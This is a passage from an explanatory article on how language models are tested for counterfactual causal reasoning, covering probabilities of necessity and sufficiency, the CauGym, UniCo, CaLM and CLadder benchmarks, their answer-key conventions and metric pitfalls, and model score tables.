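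The program then computes the answer using a twin network, a graph containing two copies of every variable. The first copy represents what happened and the second what would have happened, and both use the same hidden coins. For PN, the program restricts the first copy to cases with X = 1 and Y = 1, sets X to 0 in the second, and calculates the exact probability that Y is 0 there. This carries out abduction, action and prediction in one calculation. Because the coins are shared, a variable has the same value in both copies whenever its causes do.

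The scores are much lower than the best ones on CauGym. The table shows percentages and includes a first-rung question, the overall probability of a variable, for comparison.

| Model | PN | PS | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5 | 21.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on UniCo | 36.9 | 40.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.0 | 30.6 | 45.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 27.2 | 31.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31 | 40 | 62 |

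To save money, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini only 100 questions of each type. Its PN score therefore has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the trained 8B model's six-point lead could be due to chance. They also ran GPT-5.4-mini without extra thinking and switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, whereas CauGym's comparison includes several models that reason at length before answering.

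Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. Over all question types, Qwen3-8B scored 35.4% on questions in symbols, 16.1% on those in code and 19.8% on those in stories. The symbols score is inflated by five types of yes-or-no question about graphs, which appear only in that form and on which Qwen3-8B averaged 55%. Without them, its symbols score is about 28%, calculated from the published scores and question counts. Dai and colleagues do not break down the PN and PS scores by form.

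### The two answer keys applied to one trial

Suppose each set included a question about the 80/30 trial, half of the patients got the drug, and the drug was the only direct cause of recovery in the graph.

A CauGym question about the upper bound on PN would give P(Y = 0 | X = 0) = 0.7, P(X = 0, Y = 0) = 0.35 and P(X = 1, Y = 1) = 0.4. The answer key would be (0.7 − 0.35) / 0.4 = 0.875. For the lower bound, the key would be 0.625. UniCo's separate coins are equivalent to the independent-response assumption here, so its key for PN would be 0.7.

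CauGym's generator also contains an assumption about individuals, taken from CaLM. Every variable has one hidden number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if U is no higher than a threshold set by the variable's causes. In the trial, the threshold would be 0.8 with the drug and 0.3 without it, and a patient's U would be the same either way. Anyone who recovers without the drug would then also recover with it, so monotonicity holds and PN in this model equals its lower bound, 0.625.

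| | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| CauGym key, lower-bound question | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| CauGym key, upper-bound question | 0.875 | 1 |
| Actual value in CauGym's model (no question asks for it) | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| UniCo key | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The shared threshold doesn't affect CauGym's answer keys for PN and PS. Independent coin flips would produce the same recovery rates, and the bounds depend only on those rates and on how many patients were treated. CauGym questions therefore don't need to include an assumption about individuals. They do include the assumption that the imaginary world has no unmentioned factors or causal relationships, which rules out hidden confounders.

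The bound in the key can be far from the value in the model that generated the numbers. In one CaLM question, humidity and temperature affect rainfall, and the stated figures imply that it rains 4.7% of the time when humidity is high and 31.4% when it is low. The task is to find the upper bound on PN, the probability that a rainy, humid day would have been dry with low humidity. The formula gives 14.6, which the cap reduces to the key of 1. In the model behind the question, however, high humidity only prevents rain, so PN is zero. The key is still correct, because the stated probabilities are also consistent with a PN of 1.

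UniCo's answer keys depend on the selector assumption. The printed code example of a counterfactual question includes this assumption, because the program draws every hidden coin once and uses the same draws for the actual and counterfactual worlds. The printed symbolic and story versions give only the probabilities. One of the templates for writing stories has a slot for the assumption, so other questions may well include it. When a question leaves it out, the stated probabilities determine only a range of possible answers.

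UniCo's answer can also change when the graph includes an intermediate variable. Suppose that the drug works only by clearing an infection. The infection clears in 87.5% of treated and 25% of untreated patients, and 90% of patients recover if it clears and 10% if it doesn't. The overall recovery rates are still 80% with the drug and 30% without it. But for some patients, the drug makes no difference to whether the infection clears, and UniCo's shared coins then give them the same recovery outcome in both worlds. This reduces PN from 0.7 to about 0.66. With CauGym's thresholds, PN would stay at 0.625. A UniCo answer key therefore depends on which intermediate steps the question's writer included, as well as on the independence of the coins.

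### Why the scores are low

Output format is the most likely explanation for Qwen3-235B's results. The model scored 0.004 on average treatment effects, which in the simplest questions only require subtracting one stated probability from another, but 0.18 and 0.23 on two harder tasks. A model of its size can subtract, so the grader probably rejected its answers for another reason, such as their layout or a response that broke off early. Its zeros on PN and PS are therefore not evidence about its causal reasoning. Format explains Llama-3.3-70B's results less well, because that model got 57% of average effects right under the same exact-match rule but only 1% of PN and PS questions.

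Exact matching can also reject sound reasoning. In the salary question, a solver could first find that the proportion of poor performers with a low salary is 0.1181 and then calculate 1 − 0.0539 / 0.1181 = 0.5436. Rounding the proportion to 0.118 gives 0.5432, which counts as wrong. Rounding probably explains some of the failures, but it cannot explain most of them, because models with the right training matched more than 90% of the answer keys.

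Arithmetic seems to matter little in CauGym. PN and PS require only one more division than average treatment effects, yet scores on them were much lower. OpenAI o3 scored 0.84 on average treatment effects and about half on PN and PS, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, 0.24 and 0.05 on the three quantities. Chen and colleagues also classified the mistakes of three of the trained models and found that hardly any of those on PN and PS were arithmetical. They write that recognising the task is the main difficulty for PN and PS, but their tables show no errors in recognising the task for these two quantities and list most of the GRPO model's mistakes as errors in substituting numbers into the formula.

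Calculation is a much larger obstacle in UniCo. GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered only 62% of questions about a variable's overall probability, which involve no counterfactuals. With up to ten variables, the solver may have to sum over many combinations of values, and a PN question requires doing so for two worlds at once. A PN score of 31% therefore reflects errors in ordinary probability as well as any errors specific to counterfactuals.

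The best explanation for the low scores on CaLM and CauGym is that the models either haven't learned the formula or don't use it. GPT-4's PN accuracy rose from 7% to 50% when the prompt included reasoning. GPT-4 also scored 12.9 points higher on PN in English than in Chinese, even though the questions come from parallel templates. The cold start added more than 60 points on both PN and PS but only four points on average treatment effects, which the 14B model could already calculate more than half the time.

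A competent model could also be marked wrong because it uses a different convention. In UniCo, a model that assumed monotonicity would disagree with the answer key on many PN and PS questions even if it calculated perfectly. The code versions that spell out the hidden coins could help measure this effect, but only if PN and PS scores were reported separately for each form. CauGym's bound questions leave less room for such disagreement because the stated numbers determine the formula's result.

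A model can lose marks on CauGym's questions about the effect of treatment on the treated because of a convention in the answer key. In one example, the probability that "appearance" is high is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question asks whether, in cases with low congestion, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The ordinary answer is no, because the probability would have dropped by 0.3847. The key gives "yes" and +0.3847, because the worked solution subtracts the counterfactual rate from the actual one and treats a positive result as yes. A CaLM example subtracts in the same order, but its yes-or-no answer agrees with the wording. CauGym's convention may partly explain why o3 scored only 0.30 on this effect, against 0.84 on the average effect. The GRPO model, which was trained on CauGym's keys, scored 0.90.

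All these scores come from models well behind the best of late 2026. CaLM's results date from 2024, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from 2025, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model that Dai and colleagues tested without extra thinking. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got about four in five of the CaLM bounds right without special training, so the low scores in CauGym's table are a poor guide to how current leading models would score.

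### What the quick gain from training shows

The 14B model's jump from 1% to 79% on PN after a small amount of fine-tuning shows that it could already read the probabilities, calculate with them and write the answer in the right format. The fine-tuning taught it which calculation to do. A low score before training is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot handle these quantities. A spreadsheet with Tian and Pearl's formulas would get nearly full marks on the bound questions.

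The same cold start reduced accuracy on two other third-rung quantities, from 0.210 to 0.156 for the effect of treatment on the treated and from 0.442 to 0.294 for the direct effect of a cause, so the gain is not evidence of a general improvement in counterfactual reasoning. A correct bound also does not show that the model carried out abduction, because Tian and Pearl's derivation has already reduced the counterfactual question to rates available from a trial and records.

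The results on the altered questions show that online reinforcement learning taught the model more than a fixed wording. But CauGym's altered questions are edited versions of CaLM questions, which come from the same kind of generator as the training data. The GRPO model improved less on benchmarks with other designs. Its accuracy rose from 0.577 to 0.719 on CLadder, from 0.433 to 0.472 on CLEAR (which tests understanding of causal graphs), and from 0.803 to 0.805 on CausalProbe-E.

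UniCo's training produced a smaller gain on PN and PS, perhaps partly because of how Dai and colleagues chose the worked solutions. For each question, they sampled two attempts from each of three open models and kept a correct one if there was any, or a wrong one if all six were wrong. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, gets only 27% of PN questions right, so the training data may contain many faulty PN solutions. By contrast, CauGym's supervised examples came from a model that had received the correct steps.

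Part of any gain on UniCo could also come from learning its convention that the hidden coins are independent. A model that started out assuming monotonicity would score higher after learning this, even if its calculations were no more accurate. Training on single values from CauGym's threshold model would have the opposite effect, moving the model's answer for the 80/30 trial towards 0.625 instead of 0.7.

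## Inferring necessity and sufficiency from a model's answers to individual cases

In CaLM, CauGym and UniCo, the model has to give a probability. In a second kind of test, it only answers yes or no. Researchers ask it about many individual cases, first as they are and then with the cause changed, and calculate PN and PS from its answers. A model could do perfectly on this kind of test without having learned Tian and Pearl's formulas.

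*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) introduced this approach to distinguish reasoning from recall. A model's training data probably include many statements about whether 6 divides 12, but are much less likely to cover whether 6 would divide 10 if 10 had 3 as a factor.

### The divisibility problem

The main example uses the rule that a number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. González and Nori draw the rule as a reasoning graph, in which "divisible by 2" and "divisible by 3" both point to "divisible by 6", and treat the graph as a structural causal model. The cause X is divisibility by 3 and the outcome Y is divisibility by 6. Only the choice of number, from 1 to 400, is random. The test has four steps.

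1. For each number, record whether 3 divides it and whether 6 does. This is the factual dataset.
2. For each number, reverse the answer about 3, leave the answer about 2 alone, and apply the rule again. This is the counterfactual dataset.
3. Build the same two datasets from a language model's answers. The direct question asks whether 6 divides the number. The counterfactual question asks the model to imagine that the number has, or does not have, 3 as a prime factor while keeping all its other prime factors. The model answers each question ten times.
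4. Calculate PN and PS from the true datasets and from the model's, and compare them.

The true datasets contain these counts:

| | Not divisible by 6 | Divisible by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, not divisible by 3 | 267 | 0 |
| Factual, divisible by 3 | 67 | 66 |
| Counterfactual, factor of 3 removed | 133 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, factor of 3 added | 133 | 134 |

Monotonicity holds, because gaining a factor of 3 never stops a number from being divisible by 6. González and Nori therefore use Tian and Pearl's point formulas. If no number had a factor of 3, none would be divisible by 6. If every number had one, the 200 even numbers would be. The formulas then give

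PN = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) = (66/400 − 0) / (66/400) = 1

PS = [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0) = (200/400 − 66/400) / (267/400) = 134/267 ≈ 0.50

Counting gives the same values. All 66 multiples of 6 would stop being divisible by 6 without their factor of 3, and 134 of the 267 numbers that lack the factor would become divisible by 6 if they had it. The PS of 0.50 depends on the list of numbers as well as on the rule, since it would be 1 if every number on the list were even.

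GPT-4's answers to the direct questions matched the factual counts exactly. Its PN was 0.984 and its PS was 0.505. A PN of 0.984 implies, by the formula, that GPT-4 wrongly said yes to about 0.3% of the questions that removed the factor of 3.

González and Nori also report two error rates. The factual inconsistency rate is the share of direct questions on which the model's answer differs from the reasoning graph's, and the counterfactual inconsistency rate is the same share for the altered questions. On the numbers from 1 to 50, GPT-3.5-turbo answered the direct questions almost perfectly but got more than 25% of the altered ones wrong. GPT-4 had a low error rate on both.

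### How the formula magnifies mistakes

González and Nori argue that a low error rate can make a model's grasp of necessity look better than it is. They took the true counterfactual answers for the divisibility problem, altered a small share of them at random, and recalculated PN 500 times. With 5% of the answers altered, the estimates ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, although the true value is 1. With 20% altered, PN came out negative, which is impossible for a probability.

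The arithmetic suggests a different explanation. The correct answer to every question that removes the factor of 3 is no, so altering a share e of the answers turns a share e of them into yes. The formula then gives, on average,

PN = (0.165 − e) / 0.165

where 0.165 is 66/400, the share of multiples of 6. Each percentage point of error lowers PN by about six points. At 5% the estimate averages 0.70, in the middle of the reported range, and at 20% it is −0.21.

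The formula is unnecessary here because the model has given an answer for both versions of every number. Tian and Pearl needed it because nobody can observe both of a patient's potential outcomes. In this test, we can count PN directly as the share of the 66 multiples of 6 for which the model answered that 6 would no longer divide the number. With 5% of the answers altered at random, the count gives about 0.95, and with 20% it gives about 0.80. The formula gives much lower values because in it, wrong yes answers about odd multiples of 3, such as 9, cancel correct no answers about multiples of 6, such as 12, even though the odd multiples have no bearing on PN.

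The individual questions are also simpler than counterfactual questions can be. Each one states the number, which is the only background factor, so the model does not have to infer it from evidence (abduction). The model only has to change one fact and apply a rule. The experimenters handle everything that involves probability by choosing the numbers and calculating the averages.

### The other problems

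González and Nori count a model as capable of reasoning on a problem if its estimates of PN and PS overlap the true pair. They resample the model's repeated answers 500 times to show the uncertainty in the estimates. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on the divisibility problem and two others, and only GPT-4's estimates for divisibility overlapped the true pair.

In the first of the other problems, EvenSum, the model decides whether the sum of three integers from 1 to 8 is even, and the cause is whether one of them, M, is odd or even. Monotonicity fails because changing M from odd to even makes some sums even and others odd, as with the drug in model B of the two-coin example. Switching M between odd and even always changes whether the sum is even, so PN and PS are both 1 by definition. But half of all sums are even whether M is odd or even, so the numerators of the formulas are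 zero and both formulas give 0.

González and Nori's method would therefore set the target at 0 for a cause that is always necessary and always sufficient. A model that ignored M could match that target, because its answers would be the same with M reversed. This may be why GPT-2, the weakest of the three models, had an accurate PN on EvenSum.

In CandyParty, Rafa shares 20 candies with Lara and Emma, and the cause is whether Lara and Emma get equal numbers. The published rules for when the party is happy are inconsistent. The main text includes the case in which all three get the same number, which is impossible with 20 candies. The question shown to the models replaces that case with "at least 2 candies" each. The printed equation requires at least two candies each in every case, so it doesn't matter whether Lara and Emma get equal numbers. These errors may be only in the write-up, but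 a reader cannot recompute the true PN and PS from it. The failures on these two problems are weaker evidence about the models than the divisibility results.

### Correct averages from wrong answers

A model can also match the true PN and PS while getting the individual cases wrong. Suppose a model's answers are wrong for all 267 numbers that are not divisible by 3. According to its answers, 6 would divide the odd ones if they had a factor of 3 but would not divide the even ones. There are 133 odd numbers and 134 even ones, so the model's PS is 133/267, or 0.498, and the true PS is 134/267, or 0.502. Both round to 0.50.

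The counterfactual inconsistency rate would reveal this model's flaw. But separate factual and counterfactual error rates don't show whether the two kinds of mistake occur in the same cases. Suppose a model answers both questions about 100 cases and makes ten factual and ten counterfactual mistakes. It answers both questions correctly in 90 cases if the mistakes overlap completely, but in only 80 if they don't overlap at all.

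*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each case as a whole. One of its puzzles has four party guests. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies, and Bill is happy if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10 candies. The cause is Anna's happiness and the outcome is Dave's.

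For necessity, each case gets one of three labels. If Anna gets 5 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 3, then Dave is happy but would not be if Anna were unhappy, so her happiness was necessary. If Dave gets 11, he would be happy anyway, so her happiness was not necessary. If Anna or Dave is unhappy to begin with, necessity does not apply. The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of all cases for which the model's two answers imply the wrong label. The sufficiency inconsistency rate is the equivalent for cases in which neither cause nor outcome occurred. Hüyük and colleagues add two rates for cases in which only the cause or only the outcome occurred, and average all four.

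Mistakes in different cases can no longer cancel out. The backwards model above would have a sufficiency inconsistency rate of 267/400, or 67%.

However, these rates can look low for a poor model because the denominator includes cases to which the question does not apply. Only 66 of the 400 numbers in the divisibility problem are relevant to necessity. A model that answered every direct question correctly and every counterfactual question wrongly would have a necessity inconsistency rate of 16.5%, and its average over the four rates would be 25%. In one of the real tests, the model got 28.9% of the counterfactual questions wrong before training, yet its sufficiency inconsistency rate was 4.3%. The rates are useful for comparing models on the same problem, but much less useful for comparing different problems.

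### Training on pairs of questions

Hüyük and colleagues used these rates to compare ways of fine-tuning Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained some versions on factual questions only, some on counterfactual questions only, and some on both. They used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the offline method from CauGym's table that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In a further version, called causal consistency feedback, the model answered the factual and counterfactual questions about a case together, and DPO trained it towards the pair of answers that implied more correct labels.

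On the party puzzle, training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that kind of question but did not lower the sufficiency inconsistency rate. Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds lowered that rate and improved the factual answers, but not the counterfactual ones. Consistency feedback improved all three.

The next tests used more realistic problems, which involved choosing breast cancer treatments, detecting faults in power lines, and answering a school maths question. The table shows the average inconsistency rate after training divided by the untrained model's rate, so values above 1 mean that training made the model more inconsistent. A, B and C form a chain in which A affects B and B affects C.

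| Relationship tested | Supervised, factual only | Supervised, both kinds | DPO, both kinds | Consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A to C, after training on A to B and B to C | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B to C, after training on A to C and A to B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
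| A to B, after training on A to C and B to C | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

On the trained relationship, every method that used both kinds of question roughly halved the inconsistency rate. When the model was trained on the two links of a chain, the gain mostly carried over to the full chain. But when the cause stayed the same and the effect changed, every method made the model worse, and consistency feedback worsened it most. Perhaps the model had learned how one particular outcome responds to the cause and applied the same pattern to another.

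Consistency feedback had the lowest rate in only two of the six rows, both of which involve inferring one link of a chain from the whole chain. Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of question had the lowest rate in three rows.

Part of the improvement also has little to do with counterfactuals. When the cause was new and the effect stayed the same, training on factual questions alone cut the rate to 0.49, almost as far as training on both factual and counterfactual questions. The factual question about an outcome is the same whichever cause is under study, and a label can be correct only if the factual answer is correct. Hüyük and colleagues similarly attribute gains of this kind in their party puzzle to better recall.

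### Multiplying along a chain of causes

Researchers can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, did this for PNS, the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it. They proved that, under certain conditions, the PNS for a chain of causes is the product of the PNS values of its links.

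The infection example from the previous section illustrates this. Under monotonicity, PNS is the rate of the outcome with the cause minus the rate without it. PNS is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625 for the drug and the clearing of the infection, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the clearing and recovery. The product is 0.5, which is also the PNS for the drug and recovery, 0.8 − 0.3. A patient's recovery depends on the drug only if the clearing depends on the drug and the recovery depends on the clearing.

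The product rule requires three things:

- The drug must affect recovery only by clearing the infection. If it also strengthened patients directly, some would owe their recovery to the drug whatever happened to the infection.
- No hidden factor may influence both links. If the patients whose infections respond to the drug were also the ones whose recovery depends on clearing the infection, the overall PNS would be higher than the product.
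- No cause may prevent its effect. Maasch and colleagues state this condition for the first cause and the final outcome, but the product needs it at every link. If a switch always turns a light off and the light's going off always sets off an alarm, the switch has a PNS of 1 for the alarm. The PNS of the switch for the light being on is 0, and so is the product.

The theorem also covers graphs in which a link is several parallel paths instead of a single arrow, as long as those paths all meet again at one variable before continuing.

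Maasch and colleagues tested models with a puzzle about eight guests at a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least 7 candies, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least 7, and so on up to Yasmin. All routes from Xinyu to Yasmin pass through Celine and then Daphne. The researchers varied the distribution of candies and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy no matter how many candies Xinyu got. From the answers they estimated the probability that Xinyu's happiness is necessary and sufficient for Yasmin's (the PNS) in four ways. One estimate used only questions about Xinyu and Yasmin. The other three multiplied the PNS values for parts of the chain, which was split at Celine, at Daphne, or at both.

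All four estimates equal the true value if a model's answers are right, but they may also equal one another when the answers are wrong. Maasch and colleagues therefore score agreement with the truth separately from agreement among the estimates. Suppose the true PNS is 0.5, as in the drug example. A model that gives 0.6 for the whole chain and 0.75 and 0.8 for its links is consistent but wrong. Another might give the correct 0.625 and 0.8 for the links but 0.2 for the whole chain, which means that it fails to combine the links correctly. An ordinary accuracy score would rank the second model higher without showing that its answers contradict one another.

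A grader can check whether a model's answers are internally consistent without knowing the truth, but a model can easily be consistent without reasoning well. For example, a model that said everyone was always happy would be perfectly consistent, because its PNS would be 0 for every link and for the whole chain.

The researchers tested seven models and calculated 1,000 estimates of each quantity for each model. A model passed the test for a quantity if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the true value. The researchers also tested four of the models with a prompt that included two worked examples.

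| Model | PNS for the whole chain, asked directly | Parts of the chain and their products |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | passed | passed |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 0% of estimates valid | over 77% of estimates valid for the parts and over 95% for the products, on average |
| GPT-4o without examples | 0% | at most 3% for any quantity |
| Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi-3 mini | 0% | at most 3% for any quantity |
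| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.1 Math | 0%, with or without examples | neither valid nor consistent overall |

With worked examples, GPT-4o was mostly right about nearby guests, and multiplying its values for the parts of the chain gave a good estimate for the whole. But when it was asked directly about Xinyu and Yasmin, it never came within 10% of the correct value. Its errors were more than ten times as large with six guests between the two as with three. In its written working, GPT-4o sometimes left out a guest on whom another's happiness depended, and sometimes stopped partway along the chain.

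The model's products were also right more often than its values for the parts. This can only happen if a value that is too high sometimes offsets another that is too low. The test compares averages and doesn't check whether the model is right about each distribution of candies, which is the weakness that Hüyük and colleagues set out to remove.

Maasch and colleagues presented this work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They describe it as a demonstration of the method on one toy problem, not a thorough benchmark. The success of o1 shows that a language model could solve the puzzle and that the questions were clear enough to answer, but not how o1 would do on larger graphs.

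### Impossible suppositions

The divisibility problem asks a model to suppose something impossible, such as that 10 is divisible by 3. Under David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the standard one in philosophy, any counterfactual with an impossible premise is trivially true. "If 10 were divisible by 3, 6 would divide it" and "If 10 were divisible by 3, 6 would not divide it" are therefore both true. A model that replies that 6 does not divide 10 may be rejecting a confusing premise, in which case its answer is not evidence of poor reasoning.

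This could account for a large part of the errors. Reversing divisibility by 3 changes the correct answer for every even number and for no odd one, so a model that ignored the supposition and reported the facts would be wrong on half of all the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate of just over 25% is about what we would expect if it did this half the time.

The wording partly clarifies the question with an instruction to keep the number's other prime factors. Adding a factor of 3 to 10, which is 2 × 5, gives 2 × 3 × 5, or 30, and removing the factor of 3 from 12 leaves 4. Read this way, the question is about a different number that does exist, and it has a definite answer. But it still ends with whether 6 divides 10, so a model may answer it literally. The wording of the other problems in González and Nori's paper varies. In a problem about ordering three numbers, the model is told to use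 the supposition even if it contradicts the numbers given. In CandyParty, the model is told to imagine that the guests "think" Lara and Emma have equal shares, which could be read as a question about a false belief.

One reply is that the supposition only has to make sense within the reasoning graph. The do-operator sets "divisible by 3" to true, leaves "divisible by 2" as it was, and applies the rule, whether or not any such number exists. GPT-4 answered almost every question as the graph requires, so a capable model can find the intended reading. This supports the answer key, but it doesn't settle whether a weaker model failed to reason or misunderstood the question.

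Models also fail when the supposition is possible. For example, Anna could easily have been unhappy, and a power line could have had a different fault. Phi-3 mini made many mistakes on problems like these before training, and six of the seven models failed the eight-guest puzzle, in which every supposition is about somebody's mood. The objection is therefore a good reason to discount the size of GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate on divisibility, but it cannot explain all the failures.

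Researchers could measure how much the wording matters by asking whether 6 divides the product of 10 and 3. This question requires the same inference but has no impossible premise. If a model got it right and the original question wrong, the original wording would be the cause of the error.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the divisibility problem or the eight-guest puzzle on models released in 2026. The closest thing to a replication is *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), which automated the writing of such questions, which earlier studies had done by hand. Its program turns a problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, into Python code, overwrites one variable, and runs the code to get the new answer. A language model then describes the change in words and adds it to the original problem as a supposition. For causes and outcomes with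 two values, Xu and colleagues use the necessity and sufficiency inconsistency rates.

Xu and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families on maths, logic and programming problems. Performance fell consistently as the changes to the problems demanded more reasoning. The test used far more questions than the original studies, and it supports their finding that models do worse on altered problems than on familiar ones. But these models are also old. Since o1 had already solved the eight-guest puzzle, today's leading models would probably solve it easily.

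*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) instead uses necessity and sufficiency to test the explanations that more recent models give for their own behaviour. A model names three features that it says influenced its response, in order of importance, and the researchers change the features to measure how necessary and how sufficient each one was. The correlation between the model's ranking and the measured ranking ranged from 0.014 to 0.755 across models, tasks and the two measures. When Claude Sonnet 5 recommended an advisor, for example, the correlation was 0.571 for necessity and 0.273 for sufficiency.

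These scores measure what a model can report about itself, so they are not comparable with the ones above. The design does let researchers observe the counterfactual directly, which they can't do with a patient, because they can give a model the same prompt with one feature changed and see how it responds.

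## What counterfactual-rung benchmarks ask and how models score

Only a small part of third-rung testing covers the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. General causal benchmarks consist mostly of questions about average effects on particular groups, questions about effects along particular causal paths, and puzzles with exact rules. The answer is usually just yes or no.

### Four kinds of third-rung question

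CLadder has four kinds of question on the counterfactual rung. The job-training and mentoring examples below come from Dai and colleagues.

- The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1], an average over only those who received the treatment. For example, how much did job training raise the wages of the workers who took it?
- The natural direct effect is the average change a cause would make if an intermediate variable stayed as it would have been without the cause. For example, how much would mentoring raise graduation rates if it left everyone's attendance unchanged?
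- The natural indirect effect is the average change from shifting only the intermediate variable. For example, how much would graduation rates rise if students had no mentoring but attended as often as they would have with it?
- A deterministic counterfactual gives exact rules and asks whether an event would have happened. For example, if a room goes dark only when someone blows out the candle, would it be dark if nobody had?

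The effect on the treated is closely related to the average treatment effect, which belongs to the second rung. Suppose half of all patients take a drug. Severe cases make up 80% of those who take it and 20% of those who don't.

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 20% |
| Mild cases | 70% | 60% |

In the records, 54% of takers and 52% of non-takers recover, a difference of only two percentage points. If severity is the only factor that influences both treatment and recovery, the drug adds 30 points to the recovery rate for severe cases and 10 for mild ones. The average effect weights these gains by each group's share of the whole population, which gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 points. The effect on the treated weights them by each group's share of the takers, which gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points.

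The counterfactual version of the question therefore changes only the weights and can be answered with ordinary probabilities, which are not enough to determine PN. This may be why Dai and colleagues put the effect on the treated on the third rung, while Clarke and colleagues put it on the second.

Natural effects are further from anything a trial of the drug could measure, because they combine taking the drug with the state the same patient would have been in without it. In the earlier example, the drug worked only by clearing the infection, which cleared in 87.5% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones. Its natural direct effect is therefore zero, and its natural indirect effect equals the total effect of 0.5.

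Suppose the drug also strengthens patients, so that with the drug 95% recover if the infection clears and 30% if it doesn't, compared with 90% and 10% without it. The direct effect, with infections held as they would be without the drug, is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.20 ≈ 0.16. The indirect effect is still 0.5. The two add up to more than the drug's total effect of 0.57, because clearing the infection raises the chance of recovery less in patients the drug has strengthened. These calculations require only the stated percentages, provided that no hidden factor influences both infection and recovery.

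### CLadder and its first results

CLadder's released set has 10,112 questions, of which 3,792 are on the third rung and 3,160 on each of the others. Some questions use familiar causes and effects. Others replace a variable with something irrelevant, as in "ear shape affects lung tar deposits", or use invented words throughout, so that a model can't rely on world knowledge. *CausalDS* (2026) and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) point out that the questions include the numbers needed to answer them.

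*CLadder* tested GPT-4 with the plain question and with a prompt called CausalCoT, which tells the model to write down the causal graph, identify the type of question, express it in symbols, collect the relevant data, derive a formula and then calculate the answer. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) later ran the full set of questions on two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and a model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

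| Model | Rung one | Rung two | Rung three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4 with CausalCoT | 83.4 | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), before debate | 90.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), after debate | 94.6 | 89.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, before debate | 93.8 | 89.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, after debate | 96.2 | 93.5 | 80.4 |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4's 60.6% on the third rung is what it would score if it knew about a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest. With the plain question, GPT-4 did almost as badly on the first rung. CausalCoT raised its score by 20 points on the first rung but only 1.5 on the third. The reasoning models scored higher, but they also did better on the first rung than on the third. Before debate, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first rung and scored 18 points lower on the third than on the second.

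### What debate adds

In CRAwDAD, a randomly chosen model answers first, using a prompt based on CausalCoT. The other model looks for flaws, and the exchange ends if it finds none. If it disagrees, the first model can defend or revise its answer, and if they still disagree, the second model gives the final answer. Each question went through one exchange, so the rows for the two models appear to cover different halves of the set.

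Debate helped most on the third rung, where it added 9 points for Qwen3 and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Disagreement was also more common there. The models' initial answers matched on 93% of first-rung questions but differed on about a quarter of third-rung questions. When the models disagreed, debate corrected a wrong answer far more often than it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their stated confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers needed checking, because it was generally as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

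Vamosi and Forkert did not test whether one model could gain as much by checking its own answer, so the improvement might come from a second attempt rather than from disagreement between models. Both models also tended to switch to a more confident opponent's answer, and confidence is not obviously a good reason to switch.

### Newer scores by type of question

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program and reported accuracy for each type separately. They doubt that high scores on these questions come from causal calculation, but the scores show which types models get wrong more often. The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, with and without reasoning.

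| Type of question | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of a variable | 62.9 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| Average treatment effect | 98.5 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 74.3 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Natural direct effect | 69.5 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
| Natural indirect effect | 63.9 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 67.1 | 72.2 | 93.4 |
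| Collider bias | 62.5 | 73.1 | 69.7 |

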